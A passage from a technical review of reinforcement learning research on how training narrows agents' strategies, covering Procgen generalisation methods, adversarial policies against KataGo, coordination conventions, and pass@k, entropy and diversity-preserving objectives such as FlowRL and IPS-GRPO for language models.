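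Those results date from 2021, and LEEP did worse in later tests. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) ran it on all 16 games, again with 200 training levels. LEEP beat PPO on Maze, Heist and BigFish and scored lower on the other 13, including Dodgeball, although a few of those differences are small. The table gives scores on new levels for some of the games and includes ExpGen, a method Zisselman and colleagues developed from the same idea.

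| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |

LEEP's worst scores come from failing to learn the games well during training, not from poor generalisation. On the training levels of StarPilot it scored 5.3 to PPO's 29.0, and on those of Miner it scored 1.9 to PPO's 11.3. One possible reason is that its four policies have to share the experience that PPO gives to one.

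ExpGen replaces LEEP's random choices with deliberate exploration. It trains ten policies to maximise reward and one more, with memory, to visit as many different states as evenly as it can. At test time the agent follows the reward policies if enough of them agree on an action. Otherwise it explores for a random number of steps at a time until enough of them agree. ExpGen solved 83% of new mazes, compared with 66% for the best earlier method. Zisselman and colleagues attribute this to how well exploration carries over to new levels. In Maze, the exploring policy did 1.7% worse on new levels than on training levels, while an ordinary reward-trained policy did 38.8% worse.

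One of their smaller experiments shows that memory alone isn't enough. They hid the walls and the goal from an agent with memory and trained it on 128 mazes. It solved 85% of those but did no better than a random policy on new ones. The agent can use its first few collisions to work out which training maze it is in and then follow the route it learned for that maze, but this plan only covers mazes in the training set. They also warn that exploring at test time is unsafe where a single wrong action can be disastrous.

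Other researchers have applied the idea to agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. Most methods for this setting penalise actions that the data don't cover. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the drawback with a two-armed slot machine. The recorded data contain only pulls of the first arm, which pays out half the time. If the penalty is large enough, an agent stays on the first arm for all 100 pulls, whatever the second arm pays. An agent trained to maximise its average reward over the plausible values of the second arm tries that arm briefly and then commits to the better one. It does slightly worse than the cautious agent if the second arm is worse, but much better if the second arm is better. On 33 standard datasets, the paper's full method was about level with the leading cautious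 methods overall and beat the best previous results on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Markovian* that ordinary reward training gives a language model no reason to learn how to abandon an approach that isn't working, because the model can reach the optimum by memorising the answers to its training problems. To test this, they trained a model with a limit of 32 tokens per answer. It learned to state the answer without reasoning and matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did poorly on new problems.

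Their alternative, BARL, rewards a model for pursuing candidate answers that its results so far haven't ruled out. In a toy task, a small network had to repeat a given symbol three times. It was trained on two symbols and tested on a third. With ordinary training, the network memorised the two solutions and failed the test, while with BARL it learned to try a new triplet after each failure and generalised well. On mathematics problems the gains were much smaller. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 60.3% with BARL against 58.4% with GRPO for one model, 65.1% against 63.5% for a second, and 59.3% against 58.9% for a third. A simpler method that rewards progress towards the right answer produced most of the gain for the first two models. In the toy task, the episode continues after a failed attempt, so the network can tell immediately that it failed. A model working on a new mathematics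 problem has to judge its own progress, which may explain some of the difference.

### Go programs and the adversaries trained to beat them

Go programs are a popular example of brittleness in strong agents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained an adversary to beat it, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% at 10 million visits, even though amateurs could beat the adversary.

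The adversary wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones and then capturing it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A human player would easily protect the group. KataGo compares thousands of continuations before each move, but it doesn't choose the moves that would save the group because it misjudges the position.

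Adding randomness may not make a strategy less brittle. It helped in Littman's ball game, but in Go both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so some deterministic strategy does as well against the worst possible opponent as any random one.

Narrowness matters more over a series of games, because a frozen KataGo keeps losing in the same way. Switching to a different program after a loss might help against the original adversary, which without further training won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs. But an expert player on Wang and colleagues' team learned the method from the game records and used it to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other people have since used it against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt. These programs may play differently, but they share the weakness, so a repertoire made up of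 them would contain several strategies and still offer little protection against somebody who understands the attack.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had introduced one in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with ring-shaped groups. This soon stopped the original adversary, but retrained adversaries kept winning. One won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against the version from December 2023, and another won 56% at 65,536 visits against the version from May 2024. A third used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

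Another defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. With a modest amount of search, the final version beat most of its earlier adversaries nearly every time. The adversary from the last round still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The training therefore made attacks harder for at least some adversaries. But the successful new attacks were mostly variations on the same ring, which a human would have found no harder to counter than the original.

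The last defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a strong Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, and a retrained adversary still beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional network is unlikely to be the cause. They suspect self-play instead, because a program that only plays opponents with its own strength and habits may rarely explore the positions that would correct its errors. They haven't tested this directly.

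If they are right, the narrowness that matters in Go is the limited range of opponents the program faces during training, which leads it to evaluate certain positions wrongly. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which might help. Giving the finished program more strategies to choose from would not help unless it also learned to detect when it was in danger.

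### Partners from other training runs

All four premises are easiest to satisfy in games where agents have to coordinate. Suppose two walkers each choose route A or route B and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Two copies of an agent that train together may settle on A, while another pair settles on B only because of chance differences early in training. Both pairs score perfectly. But a walker from the first pair and one from the second will choose different routes every time and earn nothing, even though they would succeed if either one switched.

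Games such as Hanabi and Overcooked allow much more elaborate conventions. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited supply of hints, so two copies of an agent can learn to use a hint about colour to mean "play your oldest card". A partner from another training run may take the same hint literally. In Overcooked, where players share a cramped kitchen, the convention might be which way to walk round the counter. An agent that fails with a new partner for this reason understands the game and pursues the right goal, but its strategy works only with partners that share its convention.

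A repertoire doesn't automatically fix this. If both walkers know both routes and switch after every failure, they swap sides each time and never meet. If each tosses a coin after a failure, they meet on the second attempt on average. Unlike in most of the earlier cases, randomness is useful here even for agents with memory, because it breaks the symmetry between them.

Partners can also differ in how willing they are to cooperate. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studies the stag hunt, in which each of two players hunts either a stag or a hare. In one example, both players earn 4 if they both hunt the stag and 1 if they both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 3 and the stag hunter loses 10.

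If a player's partner hunts the stag with probability θ, hunting the stag earns the player 4θ − 10(1 − θ) on average and hunting the hare earns 3θ + (1 − θ), so the stag is the better choice only if θ is above 11/12. If both players start below that value, policy gradients push both towards hares. If each player's starting probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that at least one starts above 11/12 is 1 − (11/12)², or about 16%, so training can end with both hunting the stag at most that often. If the lone stag hunter loses 100 instead of 10, the limit is about 2%. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with PPO, the players rarely reached the stag outcome, and did so less often as the potential loss grew.

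The players that end up hunting hares have a worse but less brittle strategy. A hare hunter that meets a stag hunter earns 3 when it could have earned 4, while a stag hunter that meets a hare hunter loses 10 when it could have earned 1. How much a narrow agent suffers from an unfamiliar partner therefore depends heavily on the strategy it has settled on.

Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by training pairs of agents on many versions of the game with randomly altered payoffs, some of which make the stag easier to find. They prove that, with N altered versions, the chance of finding the stag outcome at least once is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is more than 99% for ten versions. They also collect the different strategies that emerge in longer games and train a new agent with memory against an opponent drawn at random from the collection in each episode. The agent isn't told which opponent it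 faces, so it has to infer the opponent's strategy from what the opponent does, and it cooperates or competes accordingly. This can't work in a single-round game, because the agent has to act before it has seen its opponent do anything.

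## Language models trained by reward

A language model that answers a question once, like any agent with only one attempt, can't switch strategies after a failure. But people often have a model answer the same question many times and keep any answer that passes a check. In that case, it matters how many different methods the model tries.

The usual way to train language models on mathematics and programming is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It often starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no reward training. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks each one by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code on test cases. GRPO or a similar algorithm then makes the correct solutions more likely, whatever method they use.

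### How pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The model's pass@k on a benchmark is the average of this chance over the benchmark's problems.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems and the base model solves each of them 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 0.10 and its pass@64 is 0.999. After training, the model solves the first problem 90% of the time and never solves the second, so its pass@1 is 0.45 and its pass@64 is 0.50. The base model overtakes the trained model at seven attempts per problem.

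Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct, not how many strategies a model uses, so a model that solves every problem by the same method on every attempt has a perfect pass@k. Rewarding correct answers doesn't have to lower pass@k. With right-or-wrong rewards and a KL penalty of weight β, the target distribution multiplies the base model's odds of success on each problem by exp(1/β). A model that matched this target on every problem would have a higher pass@k than the base model at every k.

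A real model can't adjust its answers to each problem separately, because they all depend on the same weights. Suppose method A solves 80% of problems, method B solves the other 20%, and the model can't predict from the question which method will work. If it uses each method half the time, its pass@1 is 0.5 and its pass@10 is 0.999. A earns more reward on average, so training moves the model towards always using A. Pass@k is then 0.8 for every k, so pass@1 has risen but pass@10 has fallen. If the model could see that A had failed, it could switch to B and solve every problem within two attempts, but independent attempts can't use each other's results.

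### Coverage before and after training

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reward training. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems to AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. The models had up to 128 or 1,024 attempts per problem.

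The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark at values of k in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. The pattern was the same for programming problems and for mathematics problems with pictures.

They also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tracked both measures over time. The figures are percentages.

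| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The losses at k = 256 are much smaller than the gains at k = 1, and they build up gradually. On MATH500, a separate benchmark, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% and then fell to 95.4%. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all the trained models did slightly better than the base model on MATH500 at k = 256.

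The trained models solved few problems that the base models never solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a set of about 50 programming problems, the model solved 23 before reward training and 20 after it, including one that it had previously failed.

Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model had merely become less random. Raising a finished model's sampling temperature, which is separate from the weight β, makes its choice of words more random. When they raised it until the trained model's entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model stayed ahead. More random wording evidently doesn't bring back the lost solutions.

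A KL penalty didn't help either. With a weight of 0.001, pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, and pass@128 was much lower. A penalty that small barely constrains the policy, which could explain why it didn't help, but not why pass@128 was lower.

Critics of pass@k object that a large k rewards lucky guesses. The answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would solve about 64% of them within 1,024 attempts. A base model's answers vary more than those of a model trained by reward, so it may benefit more from luck.

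To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that the models solved least often. In the school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME, they first removed questions that a model could sometimes guess without reasoning. Of the hardest questions left, the base model had valid reasoning for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. Six questions are too few to show how much luck contributes to the AIME results. Luck can't explain much of the pattern in programming, because a wrong program rarely passes every test.

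### Whether models trade entropy for reward

Entropy is much cheaper to measure than pass@k, so engineers often use it to monitor variety. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models from four families on mathematics and programming, without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. Entropy per token fell steeply while accuracy rose and then levelled off. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. Accuracy R on test problems closely followed the curve

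R = −a exp(H) + b,

where H is the entropy and the constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. When the entropy reaches zero, accuracy can rise no further than b − a. Cui and colleagues fitted the constants for the Qwen2.5 models to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

They conclude that models trade entropy for reward. The curve alone can't establish this, because reward and entropy each move mostly in one direction during a run, and entropy also falls when a model just stops giving wrong answers. In the earlier example with two good routes and a swamp, the natural gradient reduces the agent's entropy from 1.03 to 0.66, yet the agent still uses both good routes in their original proportions.

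Cui and colleagues also derive what makes entropy fall. If a small update changes the score z of each option by Δz, then

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π, Δz),

where Cov is the covariance when options are drawn from the policy. Entropy falls if the update mostly favours options that are already likely. In the swamp example, the ordinary gradient initially changes the scores at rates of 0.1, 0.06 and −0.16. The covariance is about 0.03, so entropy starts to fall at that rate. If the third route led to a better goal worth 2, all three changes would have the opposite sign, and entropy would start to rise at the same rate. Rewarding a common success therefore narrows a policy, while rewarding a rare one widens it, at least at first.

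The results of later tests seem to conflict, but the tests examined different parts of this account. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy predicts performance. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and computed rank correlations between its entropy and its average score over 64 attempts. The correlation was 0.42 on AIME 2024, between −0.15 and 0.09 on four other mathematics benchmarks, −0.89 on programming and 0.63 on following instructions. The correlations between entropy and pass@64 on the mathematics benchmarks ranged from 0.13 to 0.59.

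In another run, an adaptive entropy bonus kept entropy near its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, and it ended higher than in a run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed. Accuracy can therefore improve without a loss of entropy. Cui and colleagues had fitted their curve to runs without such a bonus, and they acknowledge that the curve may not be universal.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested whether the covariance predicts changes in entropy. They trained Qwen models of two sizes with six methods and compared successive checkpoints. The formula predicted the direction of change correctly in 42 of 44 cases, and predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.97. But Yu and colleagues agree with Jin and colleagues that entropy is a poor guide to accuracy. One method brought entropy close to zero a quarter of the way through training, yet the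 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still scored 71.0% on MATH500, compared with 71.8% for GRPO.

This is partly because entropy per token combines several kinds of variation. Yu and colleagues found higher entropy in wrong answers than in correct ones for all 12 trained models. *Reasoning with Exploration* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found higher entropy at words such as "because" and "however", and in sentences where a model checks its own work. A fall in entropy can therefore mean fewer errors, more uniform wording or fewer methods.

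Yu and colleagues separated these by grouping valid correct solutions by method and calculating the effective number of methods, which is the exponential of the entropy over methods. Two equally common methods count as 2, and the number approaches 1 if one of them almost disappears. Every trained model lost some variety, keeping between 84% and 99.9% of the base model's effective number. A shift from two equally common methods to a split of 79% and 21% would reduce the effective number to about 84% of its original value. The average loss is therefore far from collapse, though individual problems may have lost much more variety.

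Models that kept more methods tended to have a higher pass@64. Among the five 7-billion-parameter models that Yu and colleagues could compare, ranking by methods kept gave the same order as ranking by pass@64. Among the six 3-billion-parameter models, the rank correlation was 0.81, but four of the six beat the base model's pass@64 despite losing some methods. These correlations are tentative because Yu and colleagues ran each training method only once per model size.

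Entropy also depends on training details that have little to do with strategies. GRPO usually limits how far a token's probability can move, for example to a 20% increase or decrease. A token with a probability of 0.01 can then rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, because a 20% increase would take it above 1. The upper limit therefore mostly holds back rare tokens. In line with this, *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one. According to *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026), entropy can also rise or fall depending on whether engineers count overlong answers as failures or leave them out.

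High entropy isn't a reliable sign of healthy training either. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports runs in which reward collapsed while entropy was rising. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes productive runs with low entropy and another run in which accuracy fluctuated while entropy stayed high.

### Whether training can go beyond the base model

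Yue and colleagues conclude that current reward training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already find, without giving it new ways to reason. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) makes the stronger theoretical claim that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. It derives this loss and the curve linking entropy to reward from the same exponential reweighting of the base model's answers. Benchmark averages don't always show such a loss. In Yue and colleagues' run, 150 steps of training raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on MATH500, though some individual problems may have become harder for the model.

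One reason for the lack of new solutions is that a model can't learn from problems it never solves. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every attempt in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the problem has no effect on the update. Even when the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain a correct answer.

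To fix this, they train the model in stages. They give it up to 256 attempts at each training problem and sort the problems by how many attempts it needs to solve them. They then pick 10 problems that the model barely solves and 10 that are slightly too hard for it, and train it on solutions written by a stronger model. Next, they train it by reward on a range of problems hard enough to be useful but not so hard that every attempt fails. They do this three times, measuring the model's abilities again each time.

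This method raised average pass@256 across five models and three benchmarks by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. Pass@1 rose for every model. In 538 cases, a base model failed to solve a problem within 256 attempts, and the trained models solved 226 of these. Total failures fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have failed in 38 cases where the base models had succeeded.

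These results show that training can extend the range of problems a model solves within a fixed number of attempts, but they don't show that reward alone can do this. The method also uses solutions from a stronger model, and Yue and colleagues found that learning from such solutions raises pass@k without any reward training. The starting scores are also surprisingly low for a DeepSeek model already trained to reason, which solved none of the AIME 2024 problems and 15% of MATH500 at the first attempt. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

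Ordinary reward training had mixed effects in the same experiments. Pass@256 rose in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in 6 and stayed the same in 2. Cai and colleagues cite more favourable findings by others who trained for longer under careful control, or who judged the reasoning as well as the answer. Cheng and colleagues report that adding an entropy-based term to the advantage improved both pass@1 and pass@k.

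AI systems have solved some open mathematical problems, which shows that they can do more than reproduce solutions people already have. To find out how much of this ability came from reward training, and whether it took the models beyond their base models, researchers would have to give the base models the same tools, search procedure and number of attempts. A search that lasts for days and can check its own results also resembles pass@k at a very large k, where a loss of coverage would matter most.

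The claim about base models also means little without a limit on the number of attempts. A softmax policy gives every text some probability, so with enough attempts a base model could in principle write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and test with at most about a thousand attempts.

Making familiar steps more reliable can let a model solve new problems within a limited number of attempts. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps in a row and the base model gets each right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a quadrillion attempts. If reward training raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will complete it about once in 13 attempts, even though it has learned no new steps. Most benchmark problems have much shorter solutions, so tests on them could miss this kind of gain.

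### Preference training and open-ended writing

A program can't check the quality of a story the way it checks a sum, so preference training relies on human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which they will prefer. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores, usually with a KL penalty.

This creates a pressure to narrow that right-or-wrong rewards don't. Two correct proofs earn the same reward, but two good stories rarely get exactly the same score. Under the standard formula, the chance that people prefer the first answer to the second is

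P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

If 60% of readers prefer the first story, its reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference model writes both stories equally often, the first is 1.5^(1/β) times as likely as the second in the target distribution. At β = 1 the ratio is 3 to 2, the same as the readers' split. At β = 0.1 it is about 58 to 1, and at β = 0.05 it is more than 3,000 to 1. A mild majority preference can therefore make a model write the same story almost every time, even if training reaches its target exactly.

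*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey by Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), lists this loss of diversity among the problems of training by reward. Jin and colleagues measured variety of wording in solutions to AIME problems, not stories. The share of distinct word sequences rose and fell with entropy during training, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Such a measure is a poor guide to whether two stories have different plots, because a model can vary its wording while telling the same story.

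### Whether lost variety causes failures on changed tasks

Most of this evidence concerns coverage, the number of problems a model solves when it gets many attempts at familiar kinds of task. Such evidence doesn't establish brittleness, which requires a shift that defeats the model's usual strategy while another available strategy would still work.

The closest evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who trained a model only on mathematics and then tested it on instruction following and programming. The average score in the table is the percentage of single attempts that succeed.

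| Training | Final entropy | Instructions, average score | Instructions, pass@64 | Programming, average score | Programming, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 22.7 | 80.5 | 3.6 | 30.1 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.12 | 30.2 | 72.9 | 7.9 | 33.5 |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.02 | 29.8 | 70.4 | 12.4 | 34.6 |
| Higher upper limit on probability increases | 0.54 | 31.4 | 66.2 | 5.9 | 32.4 |
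| No learning from above-average answers | 0.88 | 33.7 | 62.1 | 3.6 | 26.5 |

With one attempt, every trained model did at least as well as the base model on both unfamiliar tasks, instruction following and programming, so none was brittle in the ordinary sense. With 64 attempts, the trained models did worse than the base model at following instructions but mostly better at programming. The two models with the highest entropy had the largest drop in instruction following with 64 attempts, so low entropy probably doesn't explain the drop.

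A better test would take two models that are equally accurate on familiar problems but differ in how many methods they use, and compare them on problems where the most common method fails but another works. Yu and colleagues count reduced robustness on unfamiliar tasks as one sign of harmful collapse, but their experiments relate the loss of methods only to coverage on familiar tasks. For language models, then, there is fairly good evidence that narrowing reduces coverage but only weak evidence that it causes brittleness.

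Narrowing is also hard to diagnose from a single piece of work. If a model doing research keeps to its first attempt when a different approach would have worked better, it may have lost the ability to produce alternatives, or it may still have alternatives but have wrongly assessed its first attempt as good enough. Running the model on the same task many times and counting the methods it uses would help distinguish these explanations.

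## Training toward a spread of good solutions

A training objective can specify a distribution over good outcomes instead of rewarding only the best one. A policy then scores lower if it rarely or never produces one of the good outcomes, even if everything it does produce is excellent. The designer has to decide how much probability each outcome should get, and can do this in several reasonable ways.

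### Three targets for the same answers

Suppose a language model can answer a question with four types of proof, and treat each type as a single outcome. Type A proofs are valid and common. Type B proofs are also valid but slightly longer and much rarer. Type C proofs are incomplete and earn partial credit, and type D proofs are wrong. The table compares three targets with the one an ordinary KL penalty produces at β = 0.1.

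| Outcome | Reward | Reference model | Proportional to reward | Uniform above 0.8 | Reference restricted to valid proofs | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 30% | 41.7% | 50% | 90.9% | 95.9% |
| B | 0.9 | 3% | 37.5% | 50% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| C | 0.5 | 27% | 20.8% | 0 | 0 | 0.6% |
| D | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | under 0.01% |
| Average reward | – | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
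| Chance of B within ten attempts | – | 26% | 99% | 99.9% | 61% | 30% |

The last row matters if A later becomes unusable. Sampling in proportion to reward will almost certainly produce B, but one in five of its proofs is incomplete. The uniform target avoids incomplete proofs, though it depends on the designer's choice of threshold, and a threshold of 0.95 would exclude B. The restricted reference, which is the filtered model described earlier, needs only a checker. It still produces A more often than B, as the reference model does.

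None of these targets makes the model more likely to try B after A has failed.

### Flow networks and FlowRL

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, train an agent to sample outcomes in proportion to their reward. They are meant for things built step by step, such as molecules or sentences. The process is like water flowing through a network of pipes from the starting state to the finished outcomes. At every junction as much water flows out as in, and the amount leaving at each outcome y equals its reward R(y). The total flow Z is then the sum of all the rewards. If the agent chooses each pipe with a probability equal to its share of the flow leaving that junction, it reaches outcome y with probability R(y)/Z.

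Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible sentences, so the agent learns Z along with the policy. When only one sequence of steps leads to each outcome, as with text written token by token, training reduces the squared error

[ln Z + ln π(y) − ln R(y)]².

If the error is zero for every outcome, π(y) equals R(y)/Z. Paths that lead to the same outcome share its reward. In the grid where Sinha and colleagues gave one destination 35 paths and the other 7, each path to the first would get 1/35 of the reward and each path to the second 1/7, so the two destinations would be equally likely.

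*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this method to language models. It replaces R(y) with π₀(y) exp(15 r̂(y)), where π₀ is the reference model and r̂ is the reward normalised within a group, as in GRPO. It also divides log-probabilities by answer length, because sums over thousands of tokens make training unstable.

This target has the same form as the target of a KL penalty, apart from the adjustment for length. Despite its name, it is not proportional to reward, and two correct answers of equal length keep the relative probabilities they had in the reference model. Zhu and colleagues show that the squared error has the same expected gradient as KL(π ‖ target). The theory therefore gives little reason to expect more variety from FlowRL than from a well-optimised KL penalty.

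With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, FlowRL nevertheless averaged 48.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, its lead was smaller, at 35.6% against 32.0% for PPO and 32.5% for GRPO. When a language model rated the variety of solutions to AIME problems, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO, the next best method.

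The results in *Back to Basics* (Li, Goncharova and colleagues, 2026) were less favourable to FlowRL on accuracy but do suggest that it preserves coverage. On the same 7-billion-parameter model and six benchmarks, FlowRL had a lower pass@1 than GRPO, 35.3% against 37.6%, but a higher pass@32, 61.0% against 54.7%. The base model's pass@32 was 57.1%. The paper's own method, which gives less credit to answers the model is already confident in, reached a pass@1 of 43.3% and a pass@32 of 68.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Li and colleagues found FlowRL slightly worse than GRPO with either one attempt or 16, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found it better with both.

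### Dividing each reward by its frequency

Inverse probability scaling, the remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose, removes the advantage that common outcomes have under the ordinary policy gradient. It replaces each reward rᵢ with rᵢ/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the current probability of outcome i, and treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. In the earlier equation for the scores, each score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, so now

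dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ (rᵢ/pᵢ − Σₖ pₖ rₖ/pₖ) = rᵢ − pᵢ Σₖ rₖ.

The scores stop changing when pᵢ = rᵢ / Σₖ rₖ, which is sampling in proportion to reward. Sinha and colleagues show only that this is a resting point, but exact training also leads there, because the scores follow the gradient of Σ rᵢ ln pᵢ, which has no other peak.

In the example with two good routes and a swamp, the agent started with probabilities of 0.5 for route A, 0.3 for route B and 0.2 for the swamp, C. Their scores now change at rates of 0, 0.4 and −0.4. The log-ratio of A's probability to B's therefore falls at a rate of 0.4, whereas under the ordinary gradient it rose at 0.04.

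In practice pᵢ is unknown, so IPS-GRPO estimates it as the share of a sampled group that ended in outcome i. It sets a minimum for this share so that rare outcomes don't produce enormous rewards. The rest of GRPO stays the same.

Sinha and colleagues first tested the method on grids where every cell is a possible outcome. Most cells have a small reward, and the few with a large reward form four symmetrical peaks in a two-dimensional grid and 16 in a four-dimensional one. The error is the distance between the agent's distribution over cells and a target distribution in which each cell's probability is proportional to its reward.

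| Method | Error, two dimensions | Error, four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| FlowRL | 0.028 | 0.00052 |
| IPS-GRPO | 0.0030 | 0.00037 |

In two dimensions GRPO and FlowRL each settled on a single peak, while IPS-GRPO found all four and had about a ninth of their error. In four dimensions its error was only 29% lower. (The errors must be averages over cells, since an agent that misses three of four peaks would otherwise be off by more than 1. Comparing errors between the two grids is therefore meaningless.)

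The smaller gain probably comes from how the method estimates probabilities. If every outcome in a group appears exactly once, the method multiplies all the rewards by the same number. GRPO's normalisation then cancels that number, so the update is the same as without the scaling. This happens more often on a grid with many more cells.

The gains were much larger on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which a language model must propose as many different hypotheses that fit the data as it can. Each problem has a finite list of valid hypotheses, and the recovery rate is the share that the model finds.

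| Method | Causal graphs | 3D block structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The figure for causal graphs is the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum share. With groups of four, the rate was 17.6%, barely above GRPO's. With groups of eight or more, it ranged from 25.6% to 43.9% with no steady trend, so the method helps at those sizes but needs tuning.

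FlowRL's poor recovery rates can be consistent with its good pass@32, because pass@32 requires only one correct answer per problem, while HypoSpace counts every valid answer that the model misses. FlowRL could keep enough variety to solve more problems without covering all the solutions to any one of them. The collapse on the grid is harder to reconcile with FlowRL's theory. The reward has four equal peaks and gives no reason to prefer one, so the preference must have come from training.

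Sinha and colleagues also trained models that design drug molecules, and counted how many different molecules exceeded a reward threshold within a fixed number of evaluations. On the SYNTH task, with a threshold of 0.85, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 molecules and the standard method, REINVENT, found 418. On ALL-AMIDE, with a threshold of 0.80, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1.

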